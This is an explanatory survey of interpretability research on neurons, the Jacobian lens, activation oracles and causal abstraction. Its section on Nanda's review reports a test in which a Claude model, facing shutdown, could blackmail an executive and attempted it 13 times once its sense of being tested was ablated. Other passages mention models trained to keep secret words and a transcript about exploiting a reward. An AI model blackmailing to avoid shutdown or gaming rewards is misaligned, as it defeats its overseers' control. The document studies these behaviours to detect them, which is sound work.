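DAS allows only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that meets five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
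- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Because every activation identifies its input, an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table, assigning each swap an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. Sutter and colleagues argue that the conditions are reasonable for language models, although the second ignores rounding in computer arithmetic and the third may fail in some models.

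Their experiments, unlike the theorem, include networks that cannot do the task. A flexible non-linear map matched an indirect-object algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. But they sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so some of their accuracy may have come from training the map.

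Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that without restrictions nearly every network implements every algorithm. They reply that a good explanation should also predict what the network does in new situations. Sutter and colleagues' own results support this reply, because their non-linear map did poorly when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. Geiger, Harding and Icard also point out that the required maps can be hard to learn, but in the equality experiments the map was hard to learn for only one of the three algorithms.

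Linear maps are preferable partly because later parts of a network can easily read information stored linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, though small recurrent networks have such representations. Linearity is still an assumption about how the model stores information, and a successful match tests that assumption only together with the proposed algorithm. Using linear maps also doesn't prevent the problem Makelov and colleagues found, since their misleading directions are linear.

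### What a semantic claim has to predict

A claim about what a component means should hold for kinds of input that were not used to find the component. Someone who finds a variable for comparing prices in Canadian dollars can test it on prices in Turkish lira. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and colleagues in which linear variables helped predict how models behave on such variants. The "Nth item" label in Chinchilla only partly passed this kind of test, because the signal weakened when the options had unfamiliar letters.

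The claim should also predict what an intervention does. A higher score for the right token is not enough, since Méloux and colleagues found different algorithms that passed every swap in the same small network. Swaps are most informative when rival explanations predict different answers. Averages can also hide where an explanation fails. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) links two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, then groups the linked inputs to separate those the algorithm describes well from those it does not.

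Finally, the claim should predict when the component does not activate. Many tests make this prediction easy by using random text. For example, the label test in *SAEBench* (2025) uses ten random excerpts and four chosen for their activation. For the invented feature above, "the contract was renewed" and "the airport terminal" would be harder cases than a sentence about a river. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) instead uses excerpts that strongly activate other neurons, so a language model has to tell one neuron's excerpts from another's.

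A label can be correct even if its component is sometimes active in the wrong place. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that a representation must carry information that the system uses, and must be capable of being wrong. Suppose the invented feature is active on "the contract was not terminated", and the model answers that the contract has ended. The feature's activity would help explain the mistake, which supports the broad label. If the model answers correctly, the label may be wrong or the model may not be using the feature there. Detection and simulation scores are the same in both cases because they compare the feature's activity only with the text, not with the model's answer.

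## Reading a model's internal states out in words

A label for a neuron or feature summarises what that neuron or feature responds to across many texts. Other methods translate a single activation, usually the whole residual stream at one token position, directly into words. Those that take less compute list words that the activation makes the model more likely to output. More ambitious methods train a second language model to answer questions about the activation. Both produce readable results, but it is hard to tell whether the words describe something the model represents and uses.

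### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The simplest of these methods, the logit lens, dates from 2020. It multiplies the residual stream after an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix, as if that layer were the last, and produces a ranked list of tokens for each layer. This works in late layers because every layer only adds to the stream, so a late vector is already close to the final one. Earlier layers represent information along different directions that the unembedding matrix can't decode, so their lists contain meaningless fragments.

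In July 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced a correction, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). It measures how a small change to an activation would change what the model goes on to say. Let h_ℓ,t be the residual stream after layer ℓ at position t. A small change there passes through the later layers and alters the final residual stream at position t and, through attention, at later positions t'. The Jacobian matrix ∂h_final,t' / ∂h_ℓ,t holds the rates of these changes. The researchers computed it on 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like that used in pretraining, and took the average:

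J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t' / ∂h_ℓ,t over all prompts, all t and all t' ≥ t

This gives one matrix per layer, which then serves for any prompt. The read-out is

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

Here norm is the model's final normalisation. The matrix J_ℓ stands in for all the layers after ℓ. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula is the logit lens.

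The averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes two things: the model's general tendency to say a word when the activation contains a concept, and the use it makes of the concept in that context. Suppose a small push along a "spider" direction has these invented effects on two logits:

| Context | "spider" | "eight" |
|---|---|---|
| A question about the number of legs | 0.1 | 2.0 |
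| A story set in a cellar | 1.5 | 0 |
| A request to name an arachnid | 2.0 | 0 |
| Average | 1.2 | 0.67 |

Using the first context alone, we would translate the direction as "eight", but using the average, we translate it as "spider". In an average over 1,000 prompts, few of them about legs, "eight" would almost disappear.

An older method, the tuned lens, also learns a linear map for each layer, but trains it to predict the model's final output, so it tends to skip the intermediate steps. On one prompt that leads from Mars to its colour, the J-lens read-out went from "color" to "Mars" to "red" in successive layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model, and the logit lens gave fragments such as "valea" until 58%. On six sets of prompts with a known, unspoken intermediate concept, the J-lens found the concept more reliably than either of the other lenses, though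 its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions.

### The J-space

At each layer, every token in the vocabulary has a J-lens vector, which is a row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ. There are more tokens than dimensions, so weighted sums of these vectors can typically produce any activation. To pick out the word-like part of an activation, Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of weighted sums that use only a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, and no negative weights. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in this set. This decomposition resembles an SAE whose dictionary comes from the model's vocabulary instead of from training. The lens can also be applied to any other vector of the right size, such as an SAE feature or the vector a neuron adds to the residual stream.

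The J-space component explains at most 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random vectors would. About 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once, but many of them are near-synonyms or belong to one topic. When Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were among the top 25 at any point across all the middle layers, and only one or two in a single layer.

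The word "workspace" in the title of Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) refers to a theory of human consciousness. But the article, a summary for general readers, states that none of the findings show whether Claude is conscious or feels anything.

### Swapping a concept the model never says

The J-lens can also change an activation. To exchange one concept for another, the researchers put the two J-lens vectors into a matrix V, measure the activation's coordinates c along them, and swap the two numbers:

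h' = h + V(σ(c) − c)

If an activation's coordinates for "spider" and "ant" are 5 and 1, the swap changes them to 1 and 5 and leaves everything outside those two directions the same. Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", but after this swap it answered "6". In another test, the model wrote a couplet ending in "the coming fight". Swapping the coordinates for "fight" and "light" at the start of the line changed the ending to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. Interventions on planned rhymes had the same effect in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

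J-lens vectors are by definition good at making the model say their own words, so an edit that makes it say "6", the number of legs an ant has, is more informative than one that makes it say "ant". On 50 two-step questions, swapping the unspoken intermediate answer for a random alternative of the same type produced the final answer matching that alternative 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

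The vector for "ant" might contain some of the direction for "6". To check, Gurnee and colleagues swapped intermediates and answers at different depths. Swapping the intermediate took effect a median of about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate before it works out the answer.

They also tested whether the model relies on the word-like part of a representation to answer two-step questions. For each of 90 questions, they found a direction for the unspoken intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations on prompts that implied the concept through different clues. They split each direction into its J-space component, which held about 10 to 15% of the variance, and the rest. Swapping the J-space component for that of another concept, such as France for China, changed the answer as intended 61% of the time. Swapping the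 rest did so 28% of the time, and 6% when they also held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values. Most of the representation therefore seems to matter little for this step, though it may serve other purposes.

Several computations can also use the same representation. Replacing the model's representation of "France" with that of "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent changed the answers to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. But the same kind of swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials across countries, months, animals and numbers, including 42 of 48 for countries and none of 48 for numbers. Either the model computes with small numbers elsewhere, or its representation of them doesn't align with the vectors for number words.

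### Arithmetic and a protein

Numbers do appear in read-outs during arithmetic. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, which requires the intermediate results 21 and then 42. All three numbers rose in the rankings together through the early middle layers, then separated in the order of the calculation. 21 reached the top about 71% of the way through the model, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. In patching experiments, the same depths mattered causally, so the order is not just an artifact of the lens.

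The model can do some of this while writing about something else. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the read-out partway through the word "crookedly" included "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". Neither number appeared in the output.

Other read-outs are more abstract. When the model was given only a fluorescent protein's amino-acid sequence, written as letters, its J-lens read-out included words for the protein's function, while the logit lens gave mostly noise and the tuned lens predicted the next letter. This shows that the model had recognised the protein. It is weaker evidence that the model can infer what an unfamiliar protein does, because green fluorescent protein is a standard laboratory tool and its sequence is widely published.

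### What the model can do without the J-space

To find out what depends on the J-space, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token position, over narrower or wider bands of layers. They kept the directions for the words the model was most likely to say next, so that the removal would not simply block the answer. On ordinary documents, most next-token predictions changed much less than on two-step questions. Where they changed, the text stayed fluent but became more generic, for example by ignoring the topic of a clinical paper.

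The results on particular tasks fell into two groups:

| Almost unaffected by the heaviest ablation | Fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions from MMLU | Two-step questions |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Factual quiz questions (TriviaQA) |
| Classifying sentiment | Translation and summaries |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Analogies and simple ciphers |
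| Finding the odd one out | Writing sonnets |

Accuracy on two-step questions dropped almost to zero. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between flexible and automatic processing. In a more controlled test, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in Sonnet 4.5's internal states while it read a Spanish passage. The model said French when asked for the passage's language, and it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. Yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The same information evidently exists in more than one form, and only some tasks use the form the lens can read.

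The division is less clear for the larger set of tasks. Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space, but performance on TriviaQA fell after the ablation. The researchers can't yet predict whether a new task will need the J-space, and they suggest that "automatic" could be defined as not needing it. If so, the finding that the model can still do automatic tasks after the ablation would be true by definition. The Spanish experiment avoids this problem because the researchers predicted in advance which answers would change.

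### Concepts the lens misses

The basic J-lens can show only concepts that have their own token. "Blackmail" appears as "black", and "prompt injection" as two separate words that a reader has to put together. Gurnee and colleagues partly solved this with a template lens for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they averaged the model's activations at the end of passages that the word would complete. Replacing the Tchaikovsky vector with the Beethoven vector changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes shows the model's eventual answer instead of the intermediate concepts, and researchers have to choose its vocabulary in advance.

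Even a correct list of words leaves out how they fit together. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a question about spiders' legs or from a story about eight spiders. Some read-outs also make no sense to a human reader, and the researchers haven't measured how often this happens.

J-lens read-outs are mostly noise in roughly the first third of layers. The model may not yet have formed any concepts it could report, or it may represent them in a way that the averaged Jacobian can't translate from layers so far from the output. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

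Most features lie outside the J-space, even in the layers where the lens works well. After excluding features that mainly promote the next token, the researchers found that at most about 15% of SAE features lined up with a small set of J-lens vectors. The others included features for the loop variable in a piece of code and for the first digit of a page range. Readers may not care about such details, but the read-outs can also miss useful information. Sonnet 4.5 broke lines of text at about the right width without any number appearing in its read-outs. When it was asked for the length of a line, the number appeared in its J-space and it answered 46. The absence of a piece of information from a read-out is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks it.

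### Nanda's review and the test on Qwen

Anthropic shared a draft with outside researchers and published their responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Nanda calls the evidence for a kind of working memory overwhelming. He had already expected one, because a model that solves a multi-step problem in a single pass has to keep the intermediate results somewhere. If many circuits need the same concept, storing it along one consistent direction that all of them can use is efficient. He doubts that these concepts match the vocabulary one for one, so he regards the J-lens as a useful approximation to this memory.

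He also explains that including effects on later tokens helps because, after "Michael Jordan", the model may retrieve "basketball" long before it is likely to output the word. Versions of the lens restricted to the current position beat the logit lens only slightly on the paper's quantitative tests.

Nanda's main alternative explanation concerns prompts such as "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The model might have a general direction for French things and another for capital cities, which add up to something close to "Paris" without the model taking two steps. Swapping France for China would then work because it changes the shared French part, and swapping Paris for Beijing should work about as well in the same layers. In Anthropic's models, the second swap worked much less well, so he considers this explanation unlikely there.

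With two junior researchers, he then tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 prompts to compute the Jacobians:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Changing which item the model says it thought of | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying text | Moderate success |
| Separate bands of early, middle and late layers | Similar, but less clean |
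| Intermediate concepts on multilingual prompts and prompts with typos | Reproduced |
| Two-step questions | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate |
| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Not reproduced |

The result on two-step questions is the most awkward because the alternative explanation predicts it. Nanda suggests that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and involved closely related pairs, such as France and Paris. He attributes the failures on rhymes and arithmetic to possible mistakes in the experiment or to a weaker model. These explanations are reasonable, but nobody has tested them. For now, the strongest evidence that the lens exposes steps of reasoning comes from Claude models, which outsiders can't examine in the same way.

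A lens can extract some semantic information from a large model with far less effort than the months of work on Chinchilla or the training of a large transcoder. Ten prompts give almost as good a lens as 1,000. The team used four prompts to make one for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, which took about an hour on eight H200 chips, but they checked it only lightly.

Nanda expects the J-lens to be most useful for suggesting explanations of odd behaviour, which other methods then have to confirm. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 once ignored fabricated search results and reported something else. The lens's read-out contained "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggested an explanation he says he would not have thought of. He also expects the lens to produce many false positives and thinks it may miss important things.

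He is more doubtful about an experiment on whether a model knows it is being tested. Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never did so in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. After Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", that share fell to 3% and the model attempted blackmail 13 times. But removing those directions also makes the model less likely to write the words. What it writes affects what it does next, so the change in behavior may come partly from the altered text rather than entirely from a change in its hidden assessment of the situation.

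The J-lens finds the variables in a model's computation, but not the algorithm that links them. It can show that 21 comes before 42, but not which heads and neurons double the number. Nanda's team found a possible exception in Qwen, whose vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". These tokens appeared in read-outs on puns, unexpected lines of verse and other ambiguous text. Pushing the model away from them made it miss more puns and rhymes, though removing them had little effect. The tokens may name a process the model is about to carry out, but they don't show how the model carries it out.

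### Training a model to answer questions about activations

Another approach trains a language model to accept activations as part of its input and answer questions about them in full sentences. These can express ideas that a list of single words can't, such as "the user seems to be testing whether I will lie". In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built general-purpose versions for four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. Each oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it examines.

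The oracle's prompt gives the number of the layer that the activations came from, one placeholder token per activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the method adds each activation v to the residual stream h at its placeholder, scaled to the same length as h:

h' = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracle then processes the rest of the prompt as usual. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples of three kinds:

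- Questions about a system prompt, such as what tone it tells the assistant to use.
- Yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true.
- Predictions of up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations.

The third kind needs no human labels, so any text can supply more of it. Training took 10 hours on one H100 chip for an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model and the equivalent of 90 hours on one H200 for Llama.

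One test used twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle was trained on activations from only the ordinary Gemma model, but it named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examines the model's internals. On Llama models that follow a hidden, encoded instruction, it scored 59% against 52%. On two of the three secret-keeping tests, it matched or beat the best method that uses only the model's text. Adding more kinds of training data usually improved the results.

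### Telling a reading from a guess

A fluent answer may have little to do with the activation. In March 2026, researchers reported that oracles often invented details or gave answers too vague to be wrong. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and their co-authors, a different group, set out to fix these problems. A subtler problem is text inversion. Activations contain a good deal of information about the surrounding text, so an oracle can reconstruct that text and answer as any reader would, without detecting anything the model itself has inferred. If a prompt describes a suspicious email and the oracle answers that the model is suspicious, that answer may be based only on how a model would be likely to react to the text.

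*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) therefore changed the training data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given another model's written reasoning and told to split it in two, then write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. This makes text inversion less rewarding, but it can't rule out guessing, because Sonnet judges what the activations might contain without seeing them.

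The new data and three other changes, such as supplying activations from five neighbouring layers, raised the average score on the team's own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. Answers became more specific and, after an initial setback, less likely to be made up. The team still calls the gain in capability marginal. On a set of narrower tasks, even oracles with extra training failed to beat simple linear probes, as SAE features had in 2025.

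One way to check an oracle's reading is to compare the oracle with a model given only the text. In one test, an oracle had to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. With activations from the last 50 tokens, the oracle scored 2.10 out of 5, higher than Qwen3-8B did when it was given the full text and asked the same question. This suggests the activations added useful information, although a stronger model might have explained more from the text alone. With only the final activation, the oracle scored 1.26.

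Another check is to ask the same question repeatedly and see whether the answers agree. On the secret-word test, a version using a single activation was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. Agreement shows that an answer is stable, but not that it comes from the activation. Oracles built on Qwen, for instance, often answered "No" to every question of a certain type, so their answers agreed perfectly even though they scored 50% on whether a model was flattering the user. Their logits still carried a real signal about flattery. In 83% of random pairs of one case with flattery and one without, the case with flattery had the higher "Yes" logit relative to "No".

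In the most convincing tests, the answer appears nowhere in the text. The secret-word tests meet this condition because the word appears in neither the prompts nor the model's replies. Showing that a model uses the word would still require an intervention that changes its hints, like the J-lens swap of "spider" for "ant".

Natural language autoencoders, another method from 2026, train one model to describe an activation in words and a second to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. This provides a check on the descriptions, because omitting important information makes the reconstruction worse. But because the two models train together, they can develop a private code in which a false statement helps the second model reconstruct the activation. Gurnee and colleagues tried to prevent this with an "oracle lens", which keeps the reconstruction model fixed while the describing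 model learns. On the blackmail scenario it produced phrases such as "personal leverage over him", but its descriptions accounted for only 31% of the variance in rescaled activations.

They also gave an automated investigator read-outs from either the J-lens or a natural language autoencoder, and had it judge 18 claims about what Claude Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts. The J-lens did about as well as the autoencoder on four transcripts but much worse on the other two. It scored 4.5 out of 10 against the autoencoder's 10.0 on a transcript about exploiting a reward, and 6.0 against 9.9 on one in which the model unexpectedly replied in Russian. However, the correct answers came from earlier work with the autoencoder, so the comparison favours the autoencoder, and any error the two methods share would be scored as correct. Nanda thinks such shared errors are possible, because both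 methods depend on how the model's embedding space is arranged.

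## Whether individual neurons can be read directly

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders, lenses and activation oracles all read a model through an added component, such as a learned dictionary or a second language model, and each component introduces its own errors. Reading neurons directly would avoid those errors, because the model itself computes with neurons. Most researchers had given up on this approach by 2023, but several studies from late 2026 argue that they gave up too early.

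### Why researchers moved away from neurons

The early results were discouraging. In 2023, OpenAI researchers automated the labelling of GPT-2's neurons and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by their most generous measure. That year, Bricken and colleagues scored the neurons of their one-layer model from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

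*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists such mixtures as one of three reasons the field moved away from studying individual neurons. The other two were that how a model represents a concept seemed to change from layer to layer, and that many neurons seemed to contribute to recalling a single fact.

Superposition is a possible explanation for the mixtures. If it is right, a neuron can combine any features that rarely occur together, so knowing one of them reveals almost nothing about the others.

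Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, rejects this explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he published in October 2026 as a researcher at the company Goodfire. He thinks that he and others misread the classic examples, and that researchers can study most neurons without first training a dictionary. He calls this a working hypothesis.

### Positive and negative poles

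In GPT-2, a neuron computes one weighted sum and puts it through a nonlinear function. Most current models use a design called SwiGLU, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums and multiplies them, after putting one through a nonlinear function:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the input to the MLP, and g and u are the neuron's two learned weight vectors, called the gate and up vectors. The function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. The neuron then adds a · w to the residual stream, where w is its fixed output vector. Some invented inputs show the effect:

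| Gate sum (g · x) | Up sum (u · x) | Activation a |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 11.4 |
| 3 | −4 | −11.4 |
| −3 | 4 | −0.6 |
| −3 | −4 | 0.6 |

The gate sum largely determines whether the neuron is active, and the up sum determines the sign of its activation. Each sign is called a pole. The positive pole adds w to the stream, the negative pole subtracts it, and the two can respond to different kinds of text. Cammarata counts jobs per pole, so a neuron with one job at each pole counts as two clean poles, even though the neuron has two jobs. The activations of GPT-2's neurons never go far below zero, so the distinction hardly matters for them.

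### Nine poles in ten

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand about 2 to 4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

These figures can't be compared directly with the 1.7% from 2023. That project tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2, while Cammarata uses better tools to count the jobs at each pole of neurons in a much newer model. Any of the changes in model, tools and criterion could account for much of the difference.

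Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages also depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. One neuron responds most strongly to Donald Trump and more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. Whether such a neuron has one job or several is partly a matter of definition. Some apparent second jobs were artifacts of the tool. For example, it looked only at the preceding text, so it missed that the Titanic neuron often fires when the next word is "boat". From the strong activations in small samples that he checked more closely, Cammarata estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures.

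He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron first detects a narrow pattern, then comes to respond to related patterns during training, and then to patterns related to some of those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", later also responded to "diy", and eventually responded to the full phrase "do it yourself", in which those two letters are never adjacent. Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think the combination was arbitrary.

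Researchers can test this explanation with saved training checkpoints, which show whether the intermediate steps occurred in the proposed order. Without checkpoints, the explanation is too easy to apply. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese account of the essay, gives the example of a neuron that begins with rapeseed flowers and extends to other yellow things, round things, dogs in fields of flowers and finally broccoli. A chain that long could connect almost any two things. Cammarata says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked, but nobody has yet published a count of how many mixed neurons developed this way.

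### The car and cat neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image network from 2014. The neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers studied such neurons partly by generating the image that activates each one most strongly. According to Leiphone, the network's training data contained so many cats and dogs that this procedure tended to add whiskers and fur regardless of what the neuron detected.

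Cammarata kept the generated images closer to the way real images activate the network, and looked for what suppresses the neuron most. He concluded that it detects V shapes. It responds to the pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame, the spray from a fireboat and the fronts of cars, and round things such as balls and wheels suppress it. "V shapes" is a more informative label than "cats and cars" because it predicts responses to things that are neither.

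The other standard example was a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into several dog neurons. In 2020, Cammarata and his co-authors argued that the network was storing the car feature in superposition for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. According to Leiphone, the supposed dog neurons respond to anything that faces the camera and looks symmetrical.

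Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%, and versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were generally interpretable. In smaller versions, one neuron responded to many kinds of car. In another test that Leiphone describes, he shrank one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable, but they responded to a wider range of features. For example, a single neuron for curves and rings replaced ten that had each detected curves at a particular angle.

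A shortage of neurons evidently doesn't always force a network to combine unrelated things. But in the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, features overlapped only when each was rarely active. Curves are common in images, so the superposition hypothesis might also predict little overlap for them. Obscure facts in a language model would be a harder case because they come up rarely.

Even if individual neurons were readable, there could still be superposition in the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, each with its own output vector, but its stream has only 4,096 dimensions. Unless those vectors mostly repeat or combine a much smaller set of concepts, the stream has to hold more concepts than it has dimensions, as it would under the superposition hypothesis. The success of sparse autoencoders doesn't settle whether superposition occurs, because, as *Understanding AI from the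 Inside* points out, dictionary methods can recover interpretable features even without it.

### Pruning the weak activations

A technical study co-written by Cammarata followed in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP is divided into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from roughly the top and bottom 3% of its activations.

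This partly answers the worry that weak activations matter, since the experiment removed them all together. But the average loss doesn't show how the damage is distributed across tokens. Suppose the loss rises from 2 to 2.058, which is 2.9%. The probability of the right token might have fallen by about 6% everywhere, or it might have stayed the same for 99 tokens out of 100 and fallen by a factor of 330 for the other one. If that token were the decisive step in a chain of reasoning, the weak activations would matter a good deal.

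Tigges and colleagues also did not prune the model's shared expert, which processes every token, as inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The experiment kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons (7.8%) in the chosen experts of each layer, or about 18% if the shared expert is counted. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss.

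The same pseudonymous group then repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed per token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number nevertheless rose in all four families of ordinary, non-expert models:

| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
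|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 and 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 and 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 and 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Larger models thus have a smaller share of their neurons active at once, but more active neurons to interpret in total. The total matters more for explaining a single prediction in full.

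Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also be less selective than they look. An expert's neurons seem unusually selective when measured only on the tokens that the router sends to that expert. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens first. The group has not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

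### Splitting a neuron's activity into modes

Most studies of polysemantic neurons look for similarities among the texts that activate a neuron. Tigges and colleagues instead study what the neuron does in each case. They trace which earlier neurons drove a strong activation and which later neurons it affected, then group activations with similar connections into what they call modes. Two texts that look unrelated can fall into the same mode if the same earlier and later neurons are involved.

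Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The team accepts that some neurons are polysemantic, but found that these have only a few modes. A second mode is less of a problem if the reader can tell from the surrounding neurons which mode is in use.

The study includes random directions as an important control. In BERT, annotators had found patterns in the top sentences for random directions about as often as in those for neurons. A method that groups activations could likewise find clear modes where the model has no real unit.

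AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a description of each. The team tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A language model used the description to judge whether a passage would activate the neuron, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A language model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Using these predictions in place of the real activations undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the damage that the test could undo at all.
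- A language model wrote texts to fit the description, and these activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% score is the weakest of these results because random text is easy to rule out. The score would mean little if descriptions of random directions did nearly as well. The simulation result is better evidence because it depends on what the activations do inside the model, but it covers only strong activations, where the team also found its descriptions most precise.

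### What a neuron adds to the stream

Shone and Dunlap did their work in Anthropic's Fellows programme and published it in late November. They also looked beyond what activates a neuron, but concentrated on its output. Since a neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector w, they used the J-lens to translate that vector into words. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

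In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neuron 2760 in layer 28 is active in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it raises the logit of "John", although its inputs make it look polysemantic. Its activation is negative, so it does this by subtracting its output weight vector from the residual stream. An automated description of when the neuron activates did not mention John.

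Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's because it concerns single activations, so a neuron that does different things in different contexts would not contradict it. A consistent output does not always amount to a consistent meaning. The "John" neuron, for example, seems to represent only the name that the program and the evangelist share. The J-lens also works poorly in early layers and shows only concepts that have their own token, so some outputs are harder to judge than "John".

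Their other two findings address the remaining objections to studying individual neurons. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, so researchers can compare neurons from different parts of a model. Each fact did depend on many neurons, and researchers usually had to change many of them to make the model get it wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so someone reading them could see how the model recalls it.

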